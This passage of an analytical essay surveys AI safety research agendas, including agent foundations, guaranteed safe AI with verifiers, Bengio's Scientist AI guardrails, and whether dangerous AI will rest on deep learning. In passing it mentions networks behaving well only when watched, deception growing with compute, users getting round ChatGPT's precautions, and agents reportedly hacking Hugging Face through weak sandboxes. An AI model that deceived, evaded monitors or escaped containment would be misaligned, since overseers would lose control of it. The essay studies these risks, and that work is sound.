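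These calculations don't involve a neural network. An engineer could type the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 into Rob's planner and have it compare the options, which would be most of the design. The game describes a property that a safe system might have, but it doesn't explain how to train a network to have this uncertainty, which is the hard part. A network has no line of code where someone could enter the 0.8, and if trainers reward it for waiting, it may learn to wait only when somebody is watching.

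### Wentworth's case for a theory of agents

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people need general theory even if all future AI systems are neural networks. For example, developers who want to check whether a trained network contains a process that pursues a goal of its own need a way to recognise one. A rough measure may work well at first, but if they train the network to score low on it, they may get a network that still pursues goals in a way the measure misses.

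Wentworth therefore wants mathematical definitions that still hold under this kind of pressure, which he calls "True Names". One example is mutual information, from Shannon's theory of communication. If the mutual information between a secret and a message is zero, nobody can learn anything about the secret from the message alone, however clever the code. An equally robust definition of "goal" or "optimiser" would let researchers inspect a network without worrying that they had missed one in an unfamiliar form, so people who study the insides of networks would be among its main users.

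This argument for general research is stronger than the prediction that deep learning will be replaced, because it holds even if deep learning lasts. Its weakness is that nobody has such a definition, and "goal" may be an everyday word that can't be defined exactly. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, which Wentworth checked for accuracy, presents his view that alignment researchers don't understand even the most basic theory of agents.

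Wentworth's main example is about markets. Researchers often model an advanced AI as maximising the expected value of a single utility function. In AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast episode, he describes theorems that seem to justify this. Roughly, if nobody can drain money from a system through a series of trades, the system must be maximising some utility function. When he tried to find a financial market's utility function, he found an economic result implying that even an ideal market may not have one, although nobody can drain money from it.

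For example, Ann and Ben own one painting together and trade only when both agree. Ann prefers painting A and Ben prefers painting B. If they have A, Ann refuses to swap it for B, and if they have B, Ben refuses to swap it for A. A single utility function would therefore have to rank the two equally. Both would rather have A plus a dollar each than A alone, so the function would also have to rank A plus the dollars above A, and therefore above B. But if they have B, Ben still refuses to swap it for A plus the dollars, because he prefers B. No single utility function fits their choices, yet nobody can trick them out of money, because they never accept a trade that makes either of them worse off.

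The example supports general research but also shows its risks. Researchers had a theorem that seemed to cover every sensible agent, but a familiar kind of system didn't fit. They might have made the same mistake about an AI. Wentworth responds by starting from things that already exist. According to *What is John Wentworth's research agenda?*, he looks for "selection theorems", which describe the kinds of agent that evolution, gradient descent or a market tends to produce across many environments. MIRI, by contrast, tended to list the properties it wanted in an agent and then search for mathematics that satisfied them. Wentworth's method has the advantage that evidence from real systems, such as bacteria or markets, can disprove his claims.

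### Can people align systems they trained rather than designed?

MIRI also made its choice because Soares expected any highly reliable AI to need at least some parts that people had built from the ground up for safety and transparency. Trainers don't build a network's goals or its model of the world that way. According to Rohin Shah, MIRI is pessimistic about prosaic AI and expects trial and error to find only solutions that appear to work.

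If MIRI is right, the problem of aligning neural networks can't be solved. Funders would then have little reason to pay for research tailored to deep learning, even if they were certain that the first dangerous AI would be a neural network.

Paul Christiano hoped for a general recipe that would turn the ingredients of a line of AI research, such as its hardware, network designs and training algorithms, into an AI that wasn't trying to do anything bad. This AI would be about as capable as the one the research would otherwise produce, and the extra cost would have to grow more slowly than the cost of the research. He expected such a recipe to exist for some lines of research but not others. Where it didn't exist, he hoped to find a clear argument why not.

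He was fairly optimistic because he thought people usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within about ten years or prove that it has no solution. Early failures are therefore weak evidence that alignment is impossible. Shah accepts this rule for clean problems but doubts that alignment is one, since nobody can state it formally without relying on vague ideas such as "trying to do something". I think he is right, and this is also a problem for MIRI, because nobody can prove that alignment has no solution for trained systems without first stating the problem exactly.

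The two sides also disagree about how much of the problem people have to solve. MIRI wants an AI that does what we want and also builds its successors safely. Christiano would be satisfied if the next generation of AI systems were in at least as good a position as we are now, because they would be smarter and better informed than us. A trained system might meet his standard but fail MIRI's.

The dispute is unsettled. MIRI's examples, such as the radio circuit, show that tests can miss dangerous behaviour, but not that aligning a trained system is impossible. Adam Gleave, another safety researcher, estimated about a 10% chance that the problem is as hard as in a caricature of MIRI's view, where any design not based on mathematical principles is unsafe. Although this is only one person's guess, the risk is too high to ignore.

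Even if MIRI is right, general research wouldn't be enough. Other developers could keep training neural networks, so somebody would have to either use the theory to build a competitive system or persuade everyone to stop. Failed attempts to align real networks would help persuade them, as Christiano argued.

### Idealised agents and real machines

General research could become more relevant to neural networks as they improve, even if it described the early ones badly. Critics often say that it describes agents nobody will build. Many classic arguments assume that an AI has a separate objective and world model, and Shah doubts that this describes future systems well. He thought the systems people were training with reinforcement learning looked more like a collection of rules of thumb that tended to earn rewards. But if people built AGI within 20 years with essentially current techniques,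 he gave a 70% chance that it would contain something like a learned optimiser.

The more recent theory is also less idealised. AIXI is separate from its environment and can hold a complete model of it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. The agent's model has to fit inside the world it describes, and the agent is made of physical parts that someone can change or that can work against each other. All of this is true of a neural network running in a data centre.

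One reader of Soares's essay sharpened the objection by arguing that assuming unlimited computing power can change the question. AIXI can look for one true model of the world, so it makes sense to ask what happens to "diamond" when that model changes. A real system would have several rough models and switch between them to save time. Its designers would need to keep the concept of diamond linked across all of them, and the reader expected ordinary AI researchers to solve that anyway. If so, the problem MIRI had picked didn't meet its own requirement that others would neglect it.

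Another reader, Jacob Cannell, argued that modern AI resembles computer graphics, where engineers combine many approximations and judge them by experiment because the full system is too complicated to analyse. Soares replied that the builders of expert systems could have said the same in the 1970s, before Judea Pearl and others worked out how to represent uncertain causes in a graph and replaced a whole class of improvised rules with one clear theory. Cannell answered that Pearl's methods quickly replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were the first to replace them almost everywhere.

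Soares then imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AGI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected a clear explanation of the method, but he mentioned that the programmer might not know either, because the AGI was just a big neural net that had trained for a long time. The second possibility is much closer to what has happened since. This is evidence against the idea that people need the missing theory to build capable AI, but not against MIRI's central worry, since Soares and Fallenstein warned about poorly understood systems like these.

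The lack of experimental correction is harder to excuse, since proofs about the off-switch game don't show whether real people and robots fit its assumptions. *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* places the field between science, where a theory has to match observations, and mathematics, where it doesn't. Soares pointed out that Turing and Church developed the theory of computation before there were computers, and that Kolmogorov gave probability a rigorous basis after centuries of paradoxes. These cases are impressive, but he picked successes, and a fair estimate would also count the theories that produced nothing useful. He and Yudkowsky later came to think that their own alignment research had failed, and MIRI has since closed its agent-foundations team. Other researchers have tested some general results on real networks, which is the most direct way to supply the missing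 correction.

The remaining objection is that a general proposal may be impossible to implement in a neural network. MIRI, the institute best known for general research, took this seriously enough to start a second line of work, tailored to machine learning. In July 2016 it added a note to its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), explaining that the paper's new title included "Agent Foundations" to distinguish it from a machine-learning agenda that would run alongside it. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, based on a 2016 talk by its researcher Jessica Taylor, sets out the newer agenda, which assumes that future AI will probably still rely heavily on something like deep learning. Taylor wasn't confident of this, but she thought it plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. She also said that even people who expect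 a different kind of AGI might study machine learning, because it is easier to make progress on today. The agent-foundations problems, by contrast, were "agnostic about the details of the system".

One problem on the newer agenda shows how hard the last step can be. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise cats from pictures of house cats and dogs, and then gets a picture of a lion. Ideally it would stop and ask a person. A method called "Knows What It Knows" learning does this by keeping several models that have all done well so far. The system answers unless the models disagree about a new example by more than a set amount, in which case it asks a person and drops the models that turn out to be wrong. Taylor explained that such a learner can, with high probability, avoid serious errors without asking too often.

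However, that guarantee holds only if the set of possible models is small or very simple and contains the true one. A large neural network meets neither condition, and the real world is too complicated for any system's hypotheses to include the exact truth. Taylor was trying a weaker assumption, that the system gives every possibility at least a fixed fraction of the probability it should get. If the fraction is one hundredth, a pattern that should get a probability of 50% must get at least 0.5%. Her early results suggested that a system could then avoid catastrophic mistakes in at least some cases, but the work was unfinished and still didn't show how to make a trained network satisfy the assumption.

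## The case for studying or building other kinds of AI

A safety theorem is of little use for a neural network that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Researchers can look for better theorems, find better ways to train networks, or work on a different kind of system. Some choose a different kind of system because they think it may overtake standard deep learning, and others because they think one would be easier to make safe.

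Preparing for a rival design is useful only if that rival, or something like it, becomes important, so evidence that deep learning will last undermines this reason for studying other kinds of AI. The same evidence doesn't undermine the case for building a safer design, which helps only if people use it. Someone who thinks deep learning will last and is dangerous has even more reason to look for a substitute.

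The philosopher David Danks gave a more general argument for variety in a 2023 interview with the science writer Bennie Mols. He worried that deep learning was crowding out everything else, and thought funding agencies should support work that companies don't want to support. Some of his examples are now out of date (he said deep learning was bad at planning and ChatGPT was bad at reasoning), but his argument about crowding out doesn't depend on them.

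### Preparing for a rival to deep learning

Tan Zhi-Xuan, who disagreed with Rohin Shah about how much attention deep learning deserves, works on machines that infer people's goals from their actions. A helpful machine has to allow for the fact that people often fail at what they are trying to do. For example, it shouldn't conclude that someone who locks themselves out of their house wanted to be outside.

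*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a probabilistic program that simulates a person pursuing a goal. The simulated person thinks ahead for a limited time, acts on a partial plan, and thinks again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The amount of thinking varies at random, so the simulated person sometimes takes a detour or reaches a dead end. To infer a real person's goal, the computer keeps many guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to the ones that match what the real person does next.

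For example, suppose there are three gems in a maze, and the computer simulates 20 people who want each gem. At a certain door, 15 of those who want the blue gem walk past, as do 4 of those who want the yellow one and 1 of those who want the red one. If the real person walks past, and the three goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that they want the blue gem is

15 / (15 + 4 + 1) = 75%

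The researchers tested the program on a game of this kind, in which each key opens only one door. They chose ten games, six of which contained a detour or a failure, and asked eight people at every sixth move which gem the player was after. The program's answers had a correlation of 0.89 with the people's average answers, compared with 0.51 for an older method, even though the researchers gave the older method access to the games in advance. The older method assumes that players plan perfectly but sometimes slip when they act. In one game, the player turned back to fetch a second key needed for the blue gem. People and the program switched their guess to blue, but the older method treated the turn as correcting a slip and kept favouring yellow.

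The program could agree with eight people and still be wrong. On a separate set of games, its top guess was correct 74% of the time after a quarter of the game, compared with 44% for the older method. After three quarters, the program was still at 74%, but the older method had reached 80%. Without advance access to the games, the older method never did better than chance.

None of this required a neural network. The researchers wrote out the rules of the game in a standard planning language, much as someone wrote out the rules of Rob's office. They also gave the program a short list of possible goals, so it could never guess any others. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) addresses the harder problem of inferring goals without a fixed list.

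Xuan expects such methods to matter partly because of a forecast. In *Beyond Preference Alignment*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Xuan doubted that language models alone would become reliable enough for much office work and expected hybrids to be needed. But the work doesn't depend on that forecast. According to *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (2017), a program of this kind can treat the planner inside it as a black box, so an engineer could presumably use a neural network as the planner.

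Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argues that people should prepare for AI that learns as the brain does. The brain is the only system we know of that has produced human-level intelligence, and some researchers are trying to work out how it learns. In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. One, which includes the cortex, acquires nearly all its knowledge during a person's life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, comes mostly from genes and supplies innate drives, such as hunger, pain and social instincts.

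On this view, someone building a brain-like AI would have to write the innate part by hand and let the rest learn. Byrnes worries that developers could copy the learning method before anyone understands the social instincts, and so build a machine with human abilities but none of the drives that lead people to care about each other. He therefore wants researchers to find out how those instincts work and which innate drives would make a brain-like AI safe.

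Shah's objection that nobody knows which rival will come next applies to both programmes, but it is weakened by the fact that both work on problems that also arise with neural networks. Developers who train a network by reinforcement learning also have to choose a reward, and those who train one on human behaviour have to allow for human mistakes. If the predicted kind of AI never arrives, only the work specific to it, such as the details of the hypothalamus, would be lost.

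### Guaranteed safe AI

The second reason for leaving standard deep learning is that another design might be safer. The best-known proposal of this kind is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose co-authors include Xuan, Stuart Russell, Josh Tenenbaum and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. It argues that developers of dangerous systems should have to give quantitative evidence that those systems are safe, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Tests can reveal failures but can't show that there are none left. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its precautions within a day of its release.

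Their design has three parts besides the AI itself:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and how uncertain those effects are.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks the AI, or each action it proposes, against both. It produces either a proof that the action meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

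One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA. An AI proposes a sequence, perhaps for a new medicine. The world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease, and the specification sets the highest acceptable risk that the product could harm people. The verifier uses the world model to calculate an upper limit on that risk. The machine makes the DNA only if that limit is no higher than the specification allows.

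Verification doesn't require understanding the AI that proposed the sequence. It doesn't require trusting the source of the proof either, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough to check a proof that took a powerful AI a long time to find. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect that people will often find a world model easier to understand than the AI's way of choosing actions. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

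The strength of the guarantee depends on each part. The paper ranks verifiers from 0, for no guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for people to read and check. Improvised testing gets a 1, and automated searches for inputs that fool the system get a 4 or a 5. The researchers think strong guarantees need at least an 8. They rank world models similarly, with opaque simulators trained on data near the bottom and models that human experts have fully checked much higher.

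Almost every part of this design can use neural networks. The AI that proposes actions can be a neural network. A language model can write the world model as a probabilistic program that experts can read. Other networks can search for proofs. Networks can even define terms in the specification, for example by determining what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image. A guaranteed safe system would therefore usually be a hybrid, and it would differ from today's hybrids mainly in that the opaque network doesn't make the final decision.

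But using a network inside the specification brings back some of the original problem. For example, a proof that a car will never hit anything its network recognises as a pedestrian doesn't cover pedestrians the network fails to recognise.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goals, and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it could act only by reporting probabilities.

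It has two parts. A world model generates theories about what caused the data, and an "inference machine" uses those theories to work out the probability of an answer to a question. As with Soares's sealed box, simpler theories that fit the data get more weight. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its initial probability, so a theory 10 bits longer than another that fits equally well is 1,024 times less likely.

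The inference machine then averages over the theories instead of choosing one. Suppose two equally simple theories explain the evidence about a drug equally well, but one gives a 10% chance of serious harm to a patient and the other gives no chance. An ordinary network might settle on the second theory and treat the drug as safe. The Scientist AI would estimate the risk at 5%. It could also be used as a guardrail, which checks what another AI is about to do. With a risk limit of 1%, it would block the drug. Dalrymple and colleagues' verifier does much the same job, and they count Bengio's earlier work as part of their own family of approaches.

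The Scientist AI would also treat what people write as evidence to explain. If a thousand websites claim that a pill cures baldness, the pill may work, or its seller may have paid for the websites. A language model trained to predict text only has to learn that people write such claims, while the Scientist AI would have to estimate how likely each explanation is.

The world model and the inference machine would both be neural networks. Calculating exact probabilities would require adding up an enormous number of possible explanations, so Bengio and colleagues want to train networks to approximate them. They compare this to Go, where the rules fit on about a page of code but playing well takes a large network. That network can learn from games generated with the rules, and the world model could similarly generate practice examples for the inference machine, which would then need less real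 data. In the short term, they plan to build a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing leading model. The project is therefore largely deep learning research with a different training objective.

Bengio and colleagues claim that their training method has one correct solution, and that more computing power should bring a network closer to it. This would be a large improvement, because in experiments they cite, deception became more common as developers used more computing power. But the method is guaranteed to reach the correct solution only with unlimited computing power, so any real network will fall short of it. As of 2025, researchers had used these methods only on narrow subjects, with networks far smaller than the leading ones.

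A system without goals can also become part of one that has them. Somebody could ask the Scientist AI what to do to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using another copy of the Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, but they say technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

Even an honest prediction can change what it predicts, as when a forecast affects an election. One proposed way to avoid this is to ask the AI about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or its answers have no effect. That removes a way for the AI to steer events through its predictions, though people who read the forecast may still react to it.

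### Objections to formal guarantees

The most common objection is that nobody can build a world model accurate enough to prove anything useful. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula that shows how errors add up. Suppose the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and the verifier proves that a plan of n steps is safe in the model. The plan is then safe in the real world with a probability of at least

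(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1%, this is about 90% for a plan of 100 steps but only 37% for a plan of 1,000 steps. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 0.001%. Nobody knows how to get near that for an AI that deals with people and the economy. Good predictions also aren't enough. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of research on these models, points out that errors in what a system observes or remembers can also lead to unsafe decisions, and can persist when the system updates itself.

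One reply is to build uncertainty into the world model. People are especially hard to predict, so the model can list a range of things a person might do, and the verifier can require the plan to be safe for all of them. This works only if the range is fairly narrow. If the model allows for a pedestrian who might leap in front of the car at any moment, the verifier will reject almost every journey.

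Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then accurate world models must be possible. This suggests that an accurate model could exist, perhaps inside an opaque network, but not that people could check it. They acknowledge that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or clarity. A verifier would also have to rule out every harmful plan, while a hostile AI needs to find only one that works.

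Their best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Engineers can then watch for signs that an assumption has failed and switch to a simpler backup system. They can also approve a system for a short time and check it again before renewing approval, which keeps n small.

A second objection is that the specification can miss what matters. Nobody has an exact definition of "harm", and rough measures can fail under optimization pressure, as Wentworth warned. The proof can also leave out part of the physical machine. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware they ran on. Similarly, the evolved circuit unexpectedly picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

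Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety have to define what they want, so this problem isn't unique to theirs. That is fair, although people may trust a system with a mathematical proof more than its specification deserves. Their case is stronger for narrow tasks, where the specification is easier to write, such as a DNA synthesis machine that provably can't make certain pathogens or computer chips that work only in permitted places. These would be useful even if no one ever wrote a specification for a general-purpose assistant.

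Bengio and colleagues' guardrail would check an action against every plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and could block it even if it is dangerous under only some of them. The guardrail would therefore sometimes block harmless actions, and it would still fail if none of the interpretations it used were right.

The last objection is cost. Proving even simple facts about ordinary software takes highly specialised work, and a company that skips it can release its product sooner. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI will take over much of this work. They also expect most of the cost to come at the start, because developers could reuse the same specifications and methods for each new system. Even if they are right, somebody has to pay that initial cost, and a company competing to release first has little reason to do so.

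A guardrail is easier to adopt than a whole new kind of AI because a company can add it to the agents it already sells. But Bengio said the guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. If so, a company might have to pay to train a second leading model just to check the first. Governments could require guardrails so that companies don't gain an advantage by skipping them. Dalrymple and colleagues add that proofs could help with treaties because rivals can check them without trusting each other.

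### Where these programmes stand in 2026

Researchers are still working out how to combine learned world models with proof. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) describes an agent that would learn to predict its surroundings while building a simpler, symbolic model for a verifier to check. This agent is still a vision, but the paper cites some early results. Researchers can measure how much a simplified model differs from the original and, in some cases, guarantee that a change in an agent's behaviour is safe. These results are useful for building guaranteed safe AI, but they are far from a verified model of an open-ended environment.

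Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the Scientist AI. In July 2026 LawZero released a paper, "Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor". Its announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes a training method that never rewards the AI for the effects of its answers on the world, so the AI would have no incentive to manipulate people. If the whole system needed to act, for example by running a search, separate code that people can inspect would carry out the action.

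The main result is a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. To cause serious harm, the AI would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and nothing in the training pushes it towards that. This claim is more precise than the one in the 2025 proposal, but a proof can't establish whether a large network trained on real data would meet the conditions.

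Bengio planned to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. Canada has now promised C$150 million in support and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

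## Whether the first dangerous systems will be built on deep learning

Something new could replace today's AI systems and still use deep learning. Yoshua Bengio's alternative, for example, would consist mostly of neural networks. People who argue about whether deep learning will last may have any of three predictions in mind.

The most specific prediction is that the first dangerous system will have today's design, a transformer trained on a huge amount of text and then with reinforcement learning. A weaker prediction is that deep learning will be the core of that system, meaning that neural networks will make most of the important choices, whatever else developers attach to them. The weakest is that deep learning will be some part of it, perhaps only the part that recognises objects in a camera image. People often treat evidence against today's design as evidence against deep learning in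 general. They also treat the success of a hybrid system as proof that neural networks are enough by themselves.

The answer also depends on what counts as dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which run on language models, autonomously hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If that counts, the first dangerous systems already exist and are built on deep learning. Safety researchers usually worry about something much worse, such as a system that people can't regain control of, and the first of those could still have a different design.

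The deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, isn't worried about either. According to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he thinks the agents did what people had asked them to do, and he blames OpenAI for badly designing the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that were supposed to contain them. He disagrees about how serious the incident was, which doesn't affect whether the agents were built on deep learning.

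### From AlphaProof to general-purpose models

Mathematics is a good test of whether neural networks need help from older kinds of AI, because critics have long doubted that networks can reason exactly. The first AI to reach medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, combined neural networks with older kinds of AI. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its main component, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof.

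AlphaProof works in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It builds a proof from "tactics", small programs that each change what remains to be proved. A transformer with 3 billion weights takes the current state of the proof as input, generates possible tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search tries the most promising tactics, Lean carries them out, and the network evaluates the results. AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, which encourages short proofs. If a problem splits into two parts that need three and five more steps, the score is −5, since only the longer part counts.

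The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 steps from proofs people had written in Lean. It then needed problems to practise on, but people had written far too few in Lean, so a language model translated about 1 million ordinary problems into 80 million formal ones. Some translations were wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still learn by trying to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement.

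AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it earned a silver medallist's score, though it took far longer than the human contestants.

AlphaProof is evidence that deep learning can be the core of a hybrid system. Its neural network guided the search for proofs and got much better at this with training. By the end of the main training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations, while earlier versions couldn't solve as many even with far more. The symbolic part, Lean, was also essential. It checked whether proofs were valid, much as the verifier would in a guaranteed safe AI, and the network learned from the results.

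A year later, general-purpose models did better without Lean. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language and kept to the contest's time limits. Former medallists, rather than the olympiad's judges, graded those proofs, but Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score with official certification.

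Hybrids also kept improving. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists several that write proofs in Lean. One, Aristotle, reached gold-medal level at the same olympiad. In the 2025 Putnam competition, a difficult contest for undergraduates, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro found proofs for several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Aristotle translated them into Lean. These problems were fairly easy by research standards, and one had already appeared in a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team.

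These results weaken the claim that neural networks can't do this kind of reasoning without a symbolic system. They also suggest that developers will keep using symbolic tools to check answers, even when the network can find the answers without them. The design of the networks' reasoning process changed during this period, as having models reason at length before they answer became a major source of progress only around 2024. The results therefore don't support the prediction that today's design will stay the same.

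### Why better scores don't settle the question

Benchmark scores show what deep learning can do, but not what a rival approach could do with the same money and talent. They also don't show whether a system that improves on many benchmarks is becoming more capable in general. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers interpret the same results differently because they disagree about what intelligence is.

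Realists about intelligence think it is a single capacity that different systems have to different degrees. When bigger models improve steadily across many tasks, realists see progress towards general intelligence. Pluralists think there are many kinds of intelligence, each suited to certain surroundings. The desert ant, for example, finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction it has walked, which works very well in an empty desert but would fail badly in a forest full of obstacles. Pluralists see the bigger models as getting better at particular benchmarks.

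The realist view leads naturally to a single overall score. In a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, a system's intelligence is

w₁ × V₁ + w₂ × V₂ + …

where each V is how well the system does in one environment and each w is the weight given to that environment. Suppose one system scores 0.9 at mathematics and 0.2 at housework, and another scores 0.5 at both. If mathematics gets 80% of the weight, the first system wins by 0.76 to 0.5. If housework gets 80%, it loses by 0.34 to 0.5. An index that combines many benchmarks has to choose weights too, and a pluralist would say that no choice is correct.

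The ARC puzzles show how hard it is to design a test that avoids this dispute. François Chollet created them to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than how well it does familiar tasks. But later models have scored highly, and a pluralist can argue that this is only because developers have become good at ARC.

An AI doesn't have to be generally intelligent to be a threat. One that was superhuman at hacking and persuasion might be very dangerous even if it couldn't fold a shirt. Scores on tests of dangerous skills are therefore more relevant to safety than any overall measure of intelligence, and a pluralist can accept them as easily as a realist can.

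### What the AAAI survey asked

The most common evidence against the view that the first dangerous systems will be built on deep learning is a survey of 475 people. AAAI, a scientific society for AI, ran it for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). In the survey, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed in reaching AGI.

News reports changed the question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described it as being about scaling up large language models, while Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* described it as being about whether neural networks alone would be enough. The difference matters because someone who expects AGI to come from a new type of neural network could doubt that current approaches will scale and still think neural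 networks alone will be enough.

The sample also has limits. About 67% of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. People chose which topics to answer questions on; just over 55% chose reasoning, for example, and 31% chose AI with a physical body. So the 76% may come from a group much smaller than 475 with a particular interest in AGI. The respondents also answered before the 2025 olympiad results.

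Another question in the survey is better evidence for hybrids. Of those who answered it, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would require AI techniques at least 50% symbolic, and 24.8% put the minimum at 75% or more. If everyone who chose the topic of reasoning answered, the 61.8% is about 160 people. What they meant by 50% is also unclear. In AlphaProof, for example, Lean checks every step and the network chooses nearly every step, and there is no obvious way to turn that into a percentage.

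The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes a survey report in which researchers thought that current systems struggled with long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously, and lacked the kind of memory people have for events. These may be good reasons to expect new ideas, but a new kind of neural network might supply the missing abilities. The survey also didn't cover whether a system could become dangerous without them.

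Even taken at face value, the survey gives safety researchers little reason to ignore current methods. Someone who calls it "unlikely" that scaling will lead to AGI could reasonably put the chance at 20%, well above the 10% that Paul Christiano thought was enough to justify working on prosaic AI.

### What LeCun and Marcus want instead

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion. In January 2026 he called large language models a dead end for superintelligence (Storyboard18, *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about AI is wrong*, 2026). By June he sounded slightly less certain, saying that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way" (Observer, *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race*, 2026).

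LeCun's main objection is that language models learn from text. He argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (reported in Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He wants AI to learn a world model from video and other sensor data, predict the results of its possible actions, and choose the best action. His preferred design, V-JEPA, learns a compressed description of the scene in a video and predicts how that description will change, without predicting details such as how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind.

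V-JEPA is still a neural network, and developers train it by gradient descent. LeCun predicts that today's design will fail and another form of deep learning will succeed. Scientific American reports that he has even called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with how networks learn. If he is right, research on how language models reason in text would lose much of its relevance, but research on neural networks in general would lose far less.

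Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of pure deep learning, wants hybrids that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. He thinks researchers have explored only a tiny part of what this approach, called neurosymbolic AI, could be. In 2023, he and Doug Lenat published a paper on what language models could learn from Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense facts and rules that Lenat had started in 1984. When they asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object on a certain date into Cyc's language, the result looked right at first, but it implied that the date was touching the object. The network had imitated the form of logic without getting the meaning right. But GPT-3 is now a very old model, so its mistake is weak evidence of what current models can do.

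Better evidence for hybrids comes from robotics. Jiayuan Mao built a system in which a neural network recognises objects and a symbolic program answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She says a pure neural network would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her system needs 70,000 and still reaches 92% with 7,000. If dangerous AI looked like this, deep learning would be part of it but not the core, because the symbolic program would do the reasoning.

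Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks adding hand-made symbolic parts is probably a mistake. In a 2019 essay, he argued that methods that use more computation for search and learning have repeatedly beaten attempts to build in human knowledge. AlphaProof is a hybrid, but it fits his argument fairly well. People built in the rules of logic, but the network learned to find proofs by practising.

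LeCun and Marcus, deep learning's most prominent critics, agree that today's models aren't enough, but LeCun rejects the alternative that Marcus recommends, so their doubts don't favour any particular successor. Neither proposes abandoning neural networks, which supports the prediction that deep learning will be at least part of the first dangerous systems. Whether it will be the core is less certain, but the record so far suggests it will.

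### How soon a new paradigm might arrive

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm and asks how long that would take. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for T years has an even chance of lasting another T. A common version of the rule puts the chance of a successor within the next n years at

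n / (T + n)

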